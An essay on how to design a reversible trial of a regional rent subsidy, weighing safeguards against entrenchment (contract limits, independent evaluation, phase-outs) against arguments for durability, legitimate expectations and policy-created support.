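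The region should choose towns at random rather than households. Suppose a lottery gave half the recipients in each town the new subsidy, worth an extra 100 dollars a month, and landlords responded by raising everyone's rent by 40 dollars. The winners would be 60 dollars a month better off than before the trial, and the losers would be 40 dollars worse off. An evaluator who compared the two groups would find a difference of 100 dollars and might conclude that tenants kept all the extra money.

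Limited enrolment also makes a trial easy to end for the wrong reasons, as happened in Ontario.

### Contracts, staff and the old system

Limiting contract length can reduce the sunk investment that gives firms a reason to defend a policy. The agency could sign a three-year contract that gave it ownership of the formula and the data, along with a working copy of the AI model. The vendor could no longer count on a renewal, so it might charge $4 million a year instead of $3 million. The agency couldn't stop landlords from renovating, but it could refuse to promise them anything beyond month 36. That refusal would also discourage investment that a good policy needs, such as new flats.

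How the trial is funded may matter too. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Stuart Kasdin says that American programmes can survive more easily if they use the tax code or guarantee benefits to everyone who qualifies. Haselswerdt found that Congress ended tax breaks more often than other programmes, which casts doubt on the claim about the tax code. But a fixed budget would at least avoid giving every eligible household a lasting legal right to the subsidy.

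Keeping the old system in working order gives the region something to return to. No study has measured how much this helps, though the 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act shows how hard it is to end a policy without an agreed alternative. Keeping 50 caseworkers whom the agency would otherwise reassign, at 80,000 dollars each per year, would cost 12 million dollars over three years. The agency could then end a failed subsidy a year sooner and avoid paying landlords another 38.4 million. On these figures, keeping the caseworkers is worthwhile if the subsidy has more than about a 31 per cent chance of failing. That threshold could be lower if half the towns stayed on the old allowance, because the agency would need some of these caseworkers anyway.

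### Evaluation and a gradual exit

An agency that runs a trial may not want to admit that it failed, and a vendor that wants another contract has even less reason to. An independent evaluator has no such stake. An independent evaluation helped end crime prediction in Baden-Württemberg, but Robodebt showed that an evaluator can't make a government act. The region could at least pay the evaluator in advance, perhaps 5 million dollars, under a contract that would continue even if a new government cancelled the subsidy.

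The last safeguard is compensation or a gradual phase-out, which counters loss aversion and reduces the real losses that make people fight a repeal. In *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, Green (2019) asks when governments should soften such losses and for whom. Coal workers and coal companies harmed by climate laws are typical cases. In the rent trial, the agency could pay 75 of the extra 100 dollars a month for three months, then 50 for three months, then 25 for three. This would cost 450 dollars per household, or 18 million in total, and would give tenants time to move or negotiate a lower rent.

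A phase-out also gives the subsidy's defenders nine more months to save it. If landlords expected compensation for their renovations, they would have less reason to be cautious, so the region might pay for investments that its promise had encouraged.

The higher vendor fee, the caseworkers and the evaluator would together cost 20 million dollars whether or not the subsidy worked. If the subsidy failed, the phase-out would bring the total to 38 million. For comparison, the extra subsidy itself would cost 144 million over three years.

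### What a small, short trial can't reveal

If the region wanted to know only how tenants would spend the extra money, it could run a much smaller trial. Suppose the change in households' monthly housing payments has a standard deviation of 200 dollars. Two groups of 2,000 households, chosen by lottery, would then be enough to measure the average effect to within about 12 dollars. But landlords would hardly notice 2,000 tenants scattered across a large region, so they wouldn't change their rents. The trial would therefore provide almost no information about the landlords' response, which caused the failure.

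The United States faced this problem when it tested housing allowances in the 1970s. One experiment, in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, paid a sample of households for three years to study how tenants responded. Another, in the counties around Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana, was open to everyone who qualified and promised payments for ten years, to study how landlords would respond to a lasting programme. Rents hardly rose, partly because recipients spent most of the money on things other than housing. The rent increase in the invented example is therefore pessimistic. But to learn how landlords behaved, the government had to offer whole communities a lasting benefit, and such benefits tend to create a constituency for keeping them.

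The length of a trial matters for the same reason. A landlord who would build new flats under a permanent subsidy may not build them for a three-year one. Rents might then rise by 80 dollars during the trial, compared with 30 under a permanent subsidy, and the region would reject a policy that could have worked. The result will be more misleading if landlords are more confident that the subsidy will end on schedule.

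Simulation can test a policy without giving anyone a stake in keeping it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) recommends it for exploring AI regulations before governments adopt them. But simulated people, such as landlords, respond only in the ways their programmers allow.

The region could instead promise the subsidy for ten years in two towns with 2,000 recipients between them, and for three years everywhere else. Landlords in those two towns would have more reason to behave as they would under a permanent policy. The extra payments there would total 24 million dollars over the ten years. The region would have to keep paying even if the policy failed, but only to a twentieth of the households.

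### Is entrenchment bad?

Using these safeguards assumes that a policy should be easy to remove. Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, usually gives the opposite advice. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain that policy analysts rarely ask whether a proposal will build a supportive constituency and last. An analyst who followed their advice would want tenants to receive large, visible payments early, which could make the trial harder to reverse.

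The main objection to entrenchment is that it's undemocratic. Entrenchment gives past decision-makers power over their successors, frustrates the present majority and can preserve a policy long after circumstances have changed. Levinson and Sachs repeat the legal scholar Julian Eule's example of a law that ends funding for nuclear weapons for ten years and can't be repealed, even if a new threat emerges that only those weapons could deter.

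Entrenchment can also make politics more bitter. In DiMaggio's interview *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr describes ordinary politics as "the politics of reversible policies". A budget rises under one government and falls under the next, so the losers can accept defeat and try again. If they expect a loss to last for decades, they have more reason to fight by any means available. Drawing on Starr's history of entrenchment, Saint-Paul (2022) similarly concludes in *Book Review* that conflict can become violent when old arrangements no longer fit the balance of power.

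Yet Starr uses "entrenchment" as a neutral term. It can protect the rule of law or public pensions as well as the privileges of the rich. He points out that climate policy has to last a long time to work, so its supporters must plan for it to survive governments that oppose it. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, call entrenchment "a legitimate goal in a democratic polity". Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* dealt with reforms that benefit the general public but have no powerful group behind them. According to the column *Kelman: How to sustain reforms* (2008), the book found that such reforms last best if they change institutions or the way policy is made.

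Durability has economic benefits too. A government that people trust to repay its debts can borrow more cheaply, and firms invest more readily if they expect the rules to stay the same. Levinson and Sachs accept these benefits and doubt that entrenchment is good or bad in general.

They also warn that trying to entrench a policy can make it worse. The legal scholar Richard Lazarus proposed ways to protect a future American climate law from repeal. One was to create tradable pollution permits, because firms that had invested in them would defend the system. A carbon tax might be the better policy, but it would give nobody an asset to protect. Courts won't enforce a statute's ban on its own repeal, so lawmakers who want a policy to last have a reason to choose designs that win support. The same could happen in a trial. If the rent law banned long contracts, a sponsor who wanted the subsidy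 to survive might make the payments more generous instead.

Much of this dispute concerns policies that their supporters already believe are good. A government adopts a trial policy because it can't yet judge it, so entrenching the policy then would protect it before anyone knew whether it deserved protection. Starr's argument about climate policy is a better reason to make a policy durable after a favourable review than during the trial. It still has some force during the trial, because three years isn't long enough to fairly test a policy that works only if people trust it to last.

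### Promises that people relied on

Even a government that is right to end a policy may owe something to people who planned around it. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, the philosopher Alexander Brown argues that an expectation about what a public agency will do is legitimate if the agency has taken on responsibility for the decision and caused the expectation. The agency then has a duty to meet the expectation unless something outweighs it. On this view, people can have a claim even if the law never entitled them to the benefit.

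An agency can create this duty by saying nothing. Trafford Council in England did not normally let people use their care payments to employ a relative who lived with them. In 2010 a woman asked whether she could pay her son to care for another man, received no clear answer and went ahead. The council knew about the arrangement by mid-2012 but did nothing for a year, then gave her four weeks' notice that the payments would stop. The local government ombudsman decided that the council's failure to warn her had given her and her son a legitimate expectation.

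Clear warnings can make it harder for people to claim that they were entitled to rely on a policy. The General Court of the European Union rejected a claim by investors in Greek government bonds who had expected the European Central Bank to go on accepting the bonds as collateral. The bank had made only general statements about the bonds and said that it did not control whether the investors' hopes would be fulfilled.

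If the rent agency told every tenant that the higher payment would end at month 36, few tenants could later say that the agency had misled them. If the agency saw 8,000 households move to more expensive homes and said nothing about the end date, it would be closer to Trafford's position. Warnings cost little to send, but they can also affect the trial's result, since tenants who take them seriously may not move and landlords may not renovate.

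Brown says in *The real price of legitimate expectations* that agencies may break a promise in the public interest but should compensate people for losses from relying on it. A tenant who spent $2,000 on moving because the agency wrongly said the subsidy was permanent would get the $2,000 back, but not the subsidy for life. If the agency had misled all 8,000 households that moved, it would owe $16 million.

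Jeremy Bentham's older and stricter principle, as Brown explains it, was that a change in the law should apply only to future claims and leave existing entitlements alone. If the region let all 40,000 households keep the extra 100 dollars for as long as they qualified, and 15 per cent of them left each year, the failed policy would cost another 320 million dollars. Compensation for reliance is much cheaper and keeps the trial reversible.

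Brown's theory covers administrative agencies, not legislatures, so it doesn't settle what a legislature owes people when it lets a law expire. But an agency's letters and advice could create claims even if the legislature was always clear about the end date.

### Does support that a policy created count?

Suppose that at month 36 most voters in the region want to keep the subsidy, but few would have wanted it if the trial had never happened. Levinson and Sachs ask when such support genuinely expresses what people want and when it is an obstacle to change. They conclude that existing theories of entrenchment can't answer the question.

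One reason to count support created by a trial is that trials are supposed to change people's minds. Voters who have lived with the subsidy know things they could not have known before, and it would be odd to run a trial and then ignore everyone it persuaded. Existing policies help shape every political opinion, and voters who prefer the old allowance may do so only because they grew up with it. If officials could dismiss support that a policy had created, they could overrule almost any majority they disliked.

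The best reply is that some of this support is not a judgement about the policy. The tenant who now pays 780 dollars would pay 880 if the subsidy were withdrawn, and so has a real interest in keeping it, but that interest exists partly because the subsidy raised the rent. A government could protect the tenant from that loss without continuing a policy that gives most of its money to landlords.

An evaluator could try to distinguish tenants who think the subsidy works from those who only fear losing it by asking whether they would recommend it to a similar town that still had the old allowance and the old rents. The first group would say yes and the second might say no, though some of the second group would recommend it anyway to protect their own payments.

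The answers could inform the vote but shouldn't replace it, because the tenants' losses are real and officials have no right to treat them as a mistake. Before the vote, the region could guarantee that the subsidy would be phased out over nine months if it ended. Tenants would then compare keeping the subsidy with losing it gradually, instead of with a bill that rose by 100 dollars the next day. More of the remaining support would reflect what people thought of the policy.
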